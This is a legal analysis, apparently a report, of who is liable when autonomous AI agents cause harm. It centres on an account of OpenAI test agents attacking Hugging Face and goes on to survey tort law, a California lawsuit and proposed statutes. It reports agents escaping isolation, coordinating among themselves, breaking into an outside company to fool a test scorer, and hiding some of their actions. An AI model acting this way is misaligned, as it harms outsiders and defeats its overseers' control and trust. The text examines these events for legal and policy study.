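In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents for its own research, so it was both developer and deployer. Unlike the companies involved in the PocketOS deletion, it couldn't point to something another company had done. The case therefore raises the more basic question of whether an AI agent's autonomy can leave nobody liable, rather than how to divide responsibility between two companies.

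### Seven hundred AI agents

On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from the agents' messages and logs. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

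Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to carry out the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the other agents cheat. The closest thing to an order came from other AI agents, one of which sent out hundreds of assignments, mostly about ways to fool the scorer.

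OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company says it found out days later from Hugging Face.

Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done this, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous AI agent. The law is clear about the liability of a person who breaks in, but less clear about that of the person's employer.

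### When an employer answers for an employee

Vicarious liability is the obvious rule to try, because it doesn't require the employer to have given an order or been at fault. To apply it, a court has to find three things.

1. The wrongdoer is an employee or someone in a similar position. English judges have included a prisoner who worked in a prison kitchen.
2. That person has committed a wrong, such as negligence or trespass.
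3. The wrong is closely enough linked to the work. American courts ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment.

Most disputes are about the link between the employee's act and the job. Suppose a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist. His employer is liable if he was on his route, and usually also if he had gone two streets out of his way for coffee, which lawyers call a "detour". If he had driven a hundred miles to see a friend, he was on a "frolic" and the employer is not liable. Breaking the employer's rules doesn't make a trip a frolic, so a company that forbids its drivers to speed is still liable if one of them speeds on a delivery and hits someone.

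It is harder to hold an employer liable for an employee's deliberate wrong. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. He had received the data for his job, but he published it out of a grudge against Morrisons. California's courts are more willing to hold employers liable, and can do so even for a deliberate wrong if it is a typical risk of the business.

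Suppose a security company gives its trainees a hacking exam, and one of them breaks into another company's computers to find out how the examiner awards marks. The security company could argue that it wanted an honest result, so the break-in served only the trainee. The victim could reply that people who practise break-ins will sometimes break into systems they shouldn't, so this is a typical risk of running such an exam. A California court could accept either argument.

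OpenAI's position would be slightly worse than the security company's, because the trainee wants a career and might cheat for his own sake. An AI agent has no private life, and so no reason to go on a frolic of its own. These agents were pursuing a distorted version of the goal OpenAI had set them, which was to pass the test.

### A surgeon, a plumber and a crane driver

An AI agent's autonomy would not help a deployer avoid liability if courts treated the agent as an employee. Employers hire skilled people for their judgement and are liable when those employees use it negligently. A hospital, for example, is vicariously liable for a surgeon it employs, even though no manager could tell her how to operate.

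But a contractor's independence does help protect the client from liability. A homeowner is usually not liable if a plumber floods the flat below, because the plumber runs his own business and decides how to do the work. The homeowner may still be liable if, for instance, they chose an obviously incompetent plumber or the work was unusually dangerous. The surgeon may have as much freedom in how they work as the plumber does, and the main difference between them is whose business they are part of.

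A third comparison fits many AI agents better than either. In a 1946 English case, Liverpool's harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a stevedoring firm, and the driver carelessly injured a man. Under the contract, the driver was the firm's employee while on hire. The firm told him what to lift but not how to work the crane, and he testified that he took no orders from anybody. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because it still had the right to direct how he worked the crane and to dismiss him. A developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers for a customer is in a similar position, since the customer sets the tasks but the developer can retrain the agent or shut it down.

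Suppose a bank had wanted AI agents to test its defences, but they had attacked another company instead. The table is based on the assumption that a court would accept the comparison between AI agents and people.

| Arrangement | Human comparison | Who is liable for the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The bank licenses the AI agents and runs them itself | The bank's own employees | The bank |
| The developer runs the AI agents, and the bank sets their tasks | The crane driver on hire | Probably the developer, and perhaps both |
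| The developer sells finished security tests and decides how to run them | An independent contractor | The developer |

The AI agents are equally autonomous in all three rows. Responsibility moves to the developer when the developer sells the agents' work as a service, because it is then running the business that caused the harm. A developer that only licenses the software has a better argument that its customer is the employer.

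Yao also uses the contractor rule to hold the developer liable, but he compares the developer to a company that gave the contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. That comparison is less convincing, because an injured person would normally sue the contractor first, and here the contractor is software. When the developer sells the work, it is simpler to treat the developer as the contractor.

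None of this would help OpenAI. If the AI agents were its employees, it was their employer. If they were part of a contractor's business, OpenAI was the contractor as well as the customer.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

These comparisons all leave out the second requirement, that the worker committed a wrong. Only a person can owe, and therefore break, a legal duty. If the AI agents did no wrong in law, OpenAI cannot be vicariously liable for the attack, however close the link between the attack and its test.

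*Operational Agency* quotes a federal appeals court that faced the same problem in 1984, in a case about baseball pitching machines. The federal government had twice sued the machines' distributor because, in the court's words, "robots cannot be sued, but they can cause devastating damage". The article also describes how, after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime and charged the safety driver instead. OpenAI's agents did not each have a human supervisor like the safety driver, so there was no obvious employee whose wrong could make OpenAI vicariously liable.

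Three proposals from 2026 try to get round this without making software a legal person.

### The phantom agent

Courts infer a person's intent from conduct, and they also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional in the same practical sense and attribute it to the people and companies behind the system. They call such a system a phantom because it affects people's legal rights but cannot itself be responsible for anything.

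Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, set out the five factors that Gervais and Nay would have a court consider, and point out that these are not yet part of any recognised legal test. Four of them can be applied to the Hugging Face attack fairly easily:

- Autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what humans directed and what the system did. The gap was very wide.
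- Persistence towards a goal despite obstacles. The attack lasted about two and a half days.
- Whether the system invited people to rely on it. It did not, since Hugging Face never dealt with the AI agents at all.
- The setting, including whether it was high-risk. OpenAI was testing hacking skills.

The fifth factor is opacity, and the evidence on it is mixed. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts, many of which included the agents' reasoning, and they could reconstruct much of what happened. But in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, an agent had disguised what it was doing, always on a small scale.

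A court using these factors would probably find the attack intentional, but it would still need a reason to treat the intention as OpenAI's. For a human employee, the reason is that the act fell within the scope of employment, and the five factors don't replace that test. The first factor even weighs against treating the intention as OpenAI's, because the further an AI agent departs from its instructions, the more its conduct looks like its own initiative and the harder it is to call that conduct the company's. A court might not worry much about this when only one company is involved. But if a bank had been running the agents, the court could not use the factors to choose between the bank and the developer.

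### Reading the log

Yao proposes that the court examine the log of the AI agent's steps and answer four questions about the step that caused the harm. Did a human set a goal? Did a chain of smaller goals connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? And did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible or affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

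For the Hugging Face attack, the first, third and fourth questions are easy to answer. OpenAI had set a goal, the agents had no permission to leave the test, and nobody confirmed anything. The answer to the second depends on how the court describes the goal. If the goal was to get a passing score, the chain from goal to attack is complete, because the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. If the goal was to solve the security exercise, the chain is broken, because cheating defeated that goal. Yao's framework treats a complete chain as a contractor's unauthorised method and a broken one as a frolic.

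In Yao's scheme, both answers tend to make the developer, here OpenAI, liable. If the agents were on a frolic, the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. But that liability may not cover models that escaped before they went on sale, because American product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products. OpenAI was running experimental versions of its models in its own research environment and had not supplied them to Hugging Face or anyone else for this purpose.

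Yao's treatment of logs is more useful here. He would count missing or altered logs against whichever company controlled the logging, because he considers reliable record-keeping part of careful design. Under that rule, OpenAI could not benefit from its own agents' tampering with some of the evidence.

### Evidence of the company's fault

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang avoid the obstacle by treating the AI agent's features as evidence about the humans who made it, rather than asking whether the agent itself committed a wrong. The agent's purpose is evidence of the makers' intent, what it could predict is evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

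The article distinguishes a system designed to infringe copyright, whose designers intended the harm, from one told to maximise engagement at all costs, whose designers may only have been reckless or negligent. OpenAI's test falls into the second category because it rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in the programs assigned to them, and nothing suggests that anyone designed it to reward attacks on outsiders.

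Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot plead ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs. Some of OpenAI's agents did record that the attack was out of bounds, but they did so while it was under way. Those warnings, which nobody read in time, are better evidence of poor monitoring than of what OpenAI could have foreseen when it started the test. Earlier escapes, if there were any, would be better evidence of foreseeability.

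The article assesses the safeguards with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. In an invented example, watching the test around the clock would have cost $300,000 and a break-in would have caused $10 million of damage. If the chance of a break-in was 5 per cent, the expected loss was $500,000 and OpenAI should have paid for the monitoring. If the chance was 1 per cent, the expected loss was $100,000 and leaving out the monitoring was not careless by this measure.

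This proposal is the most workable of the three for the Hugging Face case, mainly because it changes the law least. Hugging Face would bring an ordinary negligence claim against OpenAI for how it designed and supervised a test, without relying on vicarious liability. It would still have to deal with the rule against recovering purely financial losses.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a similar approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the intrusion "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", but the case rests on the company's own conduct. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, deliberately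 left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, by misleading customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. He also alleges a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's health, safety or comfort. Neither claim requires him to show that an AI agent committed a wrong.

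The usual remedy for a nuisance is an order to end a continuing danger, but the Hugging Face attack is over. That may be why the complaint gives so much space to other incidents, including intrusions into foreign government databases with health information and into OpenAI's own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The count alone is a poor measure of how serious those cases were, and only the earlier ones are relevant to what OpenAI could foresee in July.

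Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations for the money they lost, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted a misleading statement once for every customer who saw it. An order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

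OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. If every major lab has identified the challenge, that suggests even careful companies have trouble preventing such behaviour, but it also means OpenAI could foresee it.

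The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and the complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

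A public interest law nonprofit had sued OpenAI in a California court by the end of September. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Alleging knowledge goes further than alleging that OpenAI should have noticed, and the difference would be crucial under hacking law.

### A break-in that nobody intended

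The main offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity, covers someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Other parts punish a person who causes damage recklessly, or even without fault, after breaking in, but the break-in itself must still be intentional. The same requirement applies when a victim sues for compensation. California's hacking statute requires the access to be knowing.

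Perplexity meant its shopping assistant to visit Amazon, but won its appeal because the user's computer, not its own, made the visit. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, started in OpenAI's research environment, so it would be easier to say that OpenAI's systems gained access, although nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

A company's intent normally comes from its employees. Some American courts also combine what different employees knew, so that a company can't escape liability by keeping each of them partly ignorant. That helps a prosecutor prove knowledge, but it doesn't establish that anyone decided to break into Hugging Face. The old rule about innocent agents doesn't establish intent here either. Under that rule, a thief who sends a small child to take a purse is guilty of theft because the thief intended it. A hacker who ordered an AI agent to break into a company would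 be guilty for the same reason, but OpenAI gave no such order.

A prosecutor might rely on wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true. The complaint's phrase "ignored or missed signs" leaves open whether anyone did this. An employee who missed the signs was at most careless, but one who saw them, suspected that agents were breaking into other companies, and chose not to investigate would be much closer to having the required state of mind.

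The law also treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. This could matter for a company that runs tens of thousands of AI agents after several escapes. The company might be almost certain that one of them will break into a computer, without knowing which agent or whose computer. But courts are usually reluctant to infer intent from such statistical knowledge. For example, a company that builds skyscrapers doesn't intend workers' deaths just because it knows that some will probably die.

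Gervais and Nay would let a court infer the missing intent from the AI agents' own conduct and attribute it to OpenAI. Their proposal is least likely to succeed here. The Ninth Circuit resolved its doubts about the hacking statute in Perplexity's favour partly because the statute is criminal, and a court that followed this reasoning would hesitate to convict a company on the basis of an intent that no human had.

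### If OpenAI had been careful

The negligence claim and much of California's case depend on showing that OpenAI fell short. Suppose instead that OpenAI had isolated the agents as well as anyone knew how, watched them constantly and stopped the attack within minutes, but Hugging Face had still suffered a loss. Hugging Face would probably have to bear that loss itself. If human employees had broken in, it might have recovered from their employer however careful that employer had been, but the rule that software cannot commit a wrong rules out that claim here. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

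The law on animals offers a way to fill this gap. A tiger makes its own choices and, like an AI agent, cannot commit a legal wrong, but its owner is strictly liable if it escapes and mauls someone, no matter how good the cage was. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. A court could treat experimental AI agents with strong hacking skills like the tiger, or it could treat earlier escapes like a dog's first bite, as evidence that the company knew its agents were dangerous.

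These rules cover physical harm, which limits the comparison with Hugging Face's case, because the victim of a break-in mostly loses time and money. An American court would have to extend the rules a long way to cover those losses. Legislators could do so more easily, and the attack has already prompted bills.

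## Statutes and bills that name who answers for an autonomous system

A legislature can specify who is liable for harm caused by an AI agent, whereas a court that wanted to apply the rules for escaped wild animals would have to stretch them. California and Great Britain have passed laws on autonomous systems, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Most of these laws and bills add responsible parties or remove defenses. Only two clearly release the person or company using the system from liability, and both do so only under certain conditions.

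### California's ban on one defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously, under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added this rule, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

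Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, was thinking of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Analysts at the California Legislature were concerned more generally that an AI system's output can seem detached from any human's control. No statute said whether that was a defence, so judges would have had to decide.

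AB 316 creates no new liability. The plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. The defendant keeps every other defence, can present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and can try to show that somebody else was at fault.

Suppose the patient sues in California over the doubled dose she received after her pharmacy used an AI agent to prepare prescriptions. The pharmacy cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent changed the dose by itself. It can still argue that a different drug made her ill, that it had tested the agent and had no reason to expect a changed dose, or that the agent's builder was mostly to blame. If she also sues the builder, it cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself either.

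The argument that nobody could have foreseen this kind of act is very close to the one AB 316 forbids, that the AI agent acted autonomously, because an agent's autonomy is often the reason nobody foresaw what it did. A judge will have to separate the two arguments, though the evidence for both may be identical. AB 316 will change little if courts easily accept that an act was unforeseeable. It will matter more if they ask only whether the general kind of act was foreseeable, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does.

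The law firm Baker McKenzie reads AB 316 as rejecting the idea that autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. That seems right, but the statute treats developers and deployers alike, so it doesn't help a court choose between them. It also refers to the fault of another "person or entity", which doesn't include an AI system, and contains no guidance on how jurors should reassign blame they would have placed on the software.

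### Britain's self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does move responsibility. It covers vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment is in control and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. George McGee's Tesla would not have met this definition, because he was supposed to watch the road.

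The Act therefore has a single threshold. A driver who has to supervise the system keeps all of a driver's duties, however much of the driving the software does. Under Interface's proposal for AI agents, liability would instead pass to developers gradually over five levels.

Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the company that manufactured the vehicle or developed its software. This company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test, and it must show that it is reputable and has enough money to perform its duties. The government can fine it, order it to correct a problem, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, can be a crime.

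The user-in-charge, the person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving, is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. If it runs a red light, the user commits no offence. The company doesn't commit the driver's offence either, but it may face an investigation and penalties. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and parking, must stay fit to drive, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. If a vehicle is authorised to travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

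Compensation follows different rules, set by the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a self-driving car injures a cyclist, who loses £200,000, the car's insurer must pay him without proof that anyone was at fault, though his own carelessness can reduce the award. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer if its software was defective. If the owner failed to install an update he knew was critical to safety, the insurer may be able to recover from him instead. The first payment therefore comes from insurance that the car's owner normally buys, and the developer pays only if the insurer can establish a claim against it.

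The 2018 insurance rules have been in force since 2021, but most of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would implement the Act in the second half of 2027 and brought forward permits for small pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. On that timetable, no user-in-charge has the immunity yet.

### Product liability for developers

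The AI LEAD Act is the American bill that comes closest to shifting legal responsibility from the deployer to the developer. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Its opening finding, that AI systems "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans to software-based systems", resembles the autonomy argument.

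The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would make a developer liable if it designed its product carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke a specific promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable if it sold a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous, even if it took "all possible care".

Under the bill, a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't defend against a claim by saying that nobody designed its AI agent to delete databases. But someone suing over careless design would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable. They would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the original design was manifestly unreasonable.

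A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the court must grant a deployer's request to be dismissed from the case if the developer is also a defendant, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the court can hold the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed.

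Suppose the pharmacy's patient proves that the AI agent was unreasonably dangerous and that she lost $500,000. If the builder is an American company with enough money, the pharmacy leaves the case and the builder owes the full amount. If the builder is bankrupt, the pharmacy may owe the $500,000 even though it followed the builder's instructions. It could claim the money back from the builder but would recover little.

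The pharmacy could leave the federal case even if its staff had approved doses without reading them, because carelessness is neither modification nor intentional misuse. The patient could probably still sue it for negligence in a state court, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, though the pharmacy might argue that its right to dismissal creates such a conflict. The bill is also confusing when both companies are at fault, because it makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused, while joint and several liability normally means that each can be made to pay for all the harm.

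Despite its opening finding, the bill covers almost any software that helps make decisions, so a deployer's release from a case does not depend on the software's autonomy. A company using a fixed scoring formula could be released as easily as one using an AI agent.

The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Cursor's cap of six months' fees or $100 might therefore be unenforceable. PocketOS might still be unable to sue under the bill. The bill covers financial harm, and its headings refer to harm "to business or consumer", but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Since the bill elsewhere distinguishes individuals from corporations, a court could conclude that companies cannot sue.

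The National Law Review reports some objections that are also made to other product liability bills, such as that this one is vague and would stifle innovation. A more specific objection is that software which keeps learning may have no identifiable defect at the time of sale. This is a real weakness, because the bill tests for an unreasonably dangerous defect "at the time of sale or distribution". The EU's directive, by contrast, keeps a manufacturer liable for software it can still update. Another objection is that the bill is retroactive. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* confirms that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

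The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. The Trump America AI Act, a Republican discussion draft from March 2026, would instead place a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Hacking without a human hacker

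Hawley also chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September 2026, prompted by incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's agents. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it adds a person who meant to break in, and there was no such person in the real case.

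Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring charges for these attacks under the current federal hacking statute, the CFAA. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thought a prosecution was more viable. In his view, only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it.

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to cover the operators and developers of AI agents. Both groups could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, but the senators' release, which Targeted News Service carried, refers only to an announcement.

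Two accounts differ on what an operator must know to be liable. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes liability for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, the operator must know that its AI agent would recklessly cause the damage. Suppose a hospital knowingly runs an AI agent to arrange appointments, with no idea that it would hack anyone, and the agent breaks into another clinic's calendar. The hospital might be liable under Mills's version but would not be under 葉's.

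Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and both accounts attribute it to the AI agent. A court might have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been reckless. This is similar to Gervais and Nay's proposal to infer intent from an AI system's conduct.

The test for developers is clearer. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its AI agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking. That is close to negligence, a low standard for a crime that Murphy says could send executives to prison. A company that tests its AI agents' hacking skills could hardly deny knowing about them, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors could not apply the bill to the Hugging Face attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

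The bill would hold operators and developers each liable for their own failings, without shifting responsibility from one to the other. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) summarises those failings as reckless deployment by users and reckless design by AI companies. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wanted Congress to go further and recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue both for losses from an AI agent's cyberattack.

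### Liability despite reasonable care

A careful developer would have a defence under the Hawley–Murphy bill but not under the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*) and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

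If the final text covers financial losses, the discussion draft could help a victim like Hugging Face even when the company could not prove negligence. But the draft is a request for comments, and Congress cannot pass it until a member introduces it as a bill.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for legislators to adopt, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models strictly liable, but only for catastrophes. The bill covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and the harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

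Those thresholds exclude nearly every case discussed so far, including the deletion of PocketOS's database. However, the developer would have to count harm over any 12-month period as well as harm from single events. If a model caused $100,000 in property damage to each of 10,000 people, the total would reach $1 billion without any single disaster.

The model bill exempts deployers, users and companies that build products on an AI model. It also rules out the defence that a model "acted on its own". Developers could be jointly and severally liable, and could not use a contract to make customers reimburse them. A developer that publishes its model's weights, which let others run and alter it, would be liable for five years after the release, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

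A careless deployer can still be sued despite the exemption, because the model bill leaves existing negligence and product liability claims in place. The institute says it concentrates the new liability on developers because the losses from a catastrophe would exceed what any victim, deployer or insurer could cover, and because smaller companies have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. That reasoning makes sense for a flaw in the model, but it is less convincing when a deployer knowingly gives an AI agent unsupervised access to a power grid, since the developer could then owe the entire loss unless a court found the deployer negligent too.

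### The case for existing law

The Trump administration opposes new rules but says it supports liability. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation.

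Existing law often doesn't produce the result Bessent described. Contract law usually binds the deployer, and developers' standard terms can leave a business customer with nearly all of its loss. To make creators liable in those cases, Bessent would need legislation like the bills the administration has not endorsed. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil is right to worry about criminal law, but his statement is too broad for civil claims, because a victim can often sue a careless company for negligence.

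A June 2026 executive order directs the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to access data for a criminal or unlawful purpose, according to Baker McKenzie. This doesn't cover a company whose AI agent unexpectedly hacks someone, so the gap in criminal liability remains.

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Mills reports that the FTC and the securities regulator have both signalled that existing obligations apply to AI, with no exemption for autonomous systems. Much like AB 316, this position denies companies the excuse that an AI acted autonomously but doesn't settle which company is responsible.

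At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans were more worried about falling behind China. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep competing or innovating in AI. At the White House the day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". A moral commitment alone would not give an injured person a claim, but a company that publicly promised safeguards and didn't provide them might face a claim for deception.

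### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, draw on medieval English animal law to assign responsibility for AI systems. Their "canine agentic framework", which Farrar (2026) describes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, classifies AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

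Pomeranians are low-risk systems with a clear owner, such as New York City's business chatbot. It told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and the city remains responsible for correcting such mistakes. Pit bulls are dangerous systems under human control, such as software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and they need closer regulation. Foxes are low-risk systems with no single owner, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered. Wolves are dangerous systems beyond anyone's control. Medieval communities tolerated foxes but tried to eliminate wolves.

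The framework usefully separates danger from autonomy, but it helps less in choosing between a developer and a deployer. A dog's keeper, not its breeder, normally answers for a bite, so the comparison seems to favour holding the deployer liable. But a developer can retrain its AI agent overnight for every customer, which a breeder can't do with the dogs it has sold.

Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems mistaken, because everyone knew whose agents they were once the attack came to light. If an AI agent became ownerless when its company lost control of it, a company could reduce its responsibility by supervising its agents badly. The rule for escaped tigers avoids this by keeping the owner liable after the escape.

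### The six texts side by side

In the table, "the other party" means the user or deployer when a statute or bill targets developers. The British entry combines the 2024 Act with the 2018 insurance rules.

| Text and status | Who is liable | Whether fault is needed | What autonomy changes | What the other party still owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316: in force in California | Whoever is liable under existing law | Depends on the claim | Neither developer nor deployer can use it as a defence | Developer and deployer both remain exposed |
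| Automated Vehicles Act 2024: mostly awaiting implementation | The self-driving entity answers to regulators, and the car's insurer pays victims | Not for the insurer's payment | Responsibility for the driving moves once nobody has to watch the road | The user must insure the car, park legally and take over when asked |
| AI LEAD Act: introduced in the Senate | The developer | Not for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Unexpected behaviour counts as part of the design | Nothing under the bill if the developer can pay, unless the deployer modified or misused the product |
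| AI Agent Accountability Act: announced by two senators | Operators and developers | Yes, knowledge for operators and a lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Prosecutors need not prove that a human intended the break-in | Each answers for its own failing |
| CLAIM Act: discussion draft in the House | The developer | No | The draft is aimed at harm caused by AI agents | Whatever existing law requires, unless the final text changes it |
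| Future of Life Institute's model bill: a template | Developers of the most powerful models, for catastrophes only | No, though harm from openly released models must be foreseeable | No developer can use it as a defence | Deployers are exempt from the new liability but not from negligence claims |

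## What each rule does to the incentive to do alignment work

The statutes and bills on AI agents differ over who should pay when something goes wrong, and companies will consider this when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Alignment work is the research, training, testing and monitoring meant to make an AI agent act as its developers and users intend, and the developer does most of it. The deployer can take other precautions, such as restricting what the agent may do and having someone watch it. A rule may give one company a reason to take precautions and give the other none.

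### The cheapest avoider and the careless cyclist

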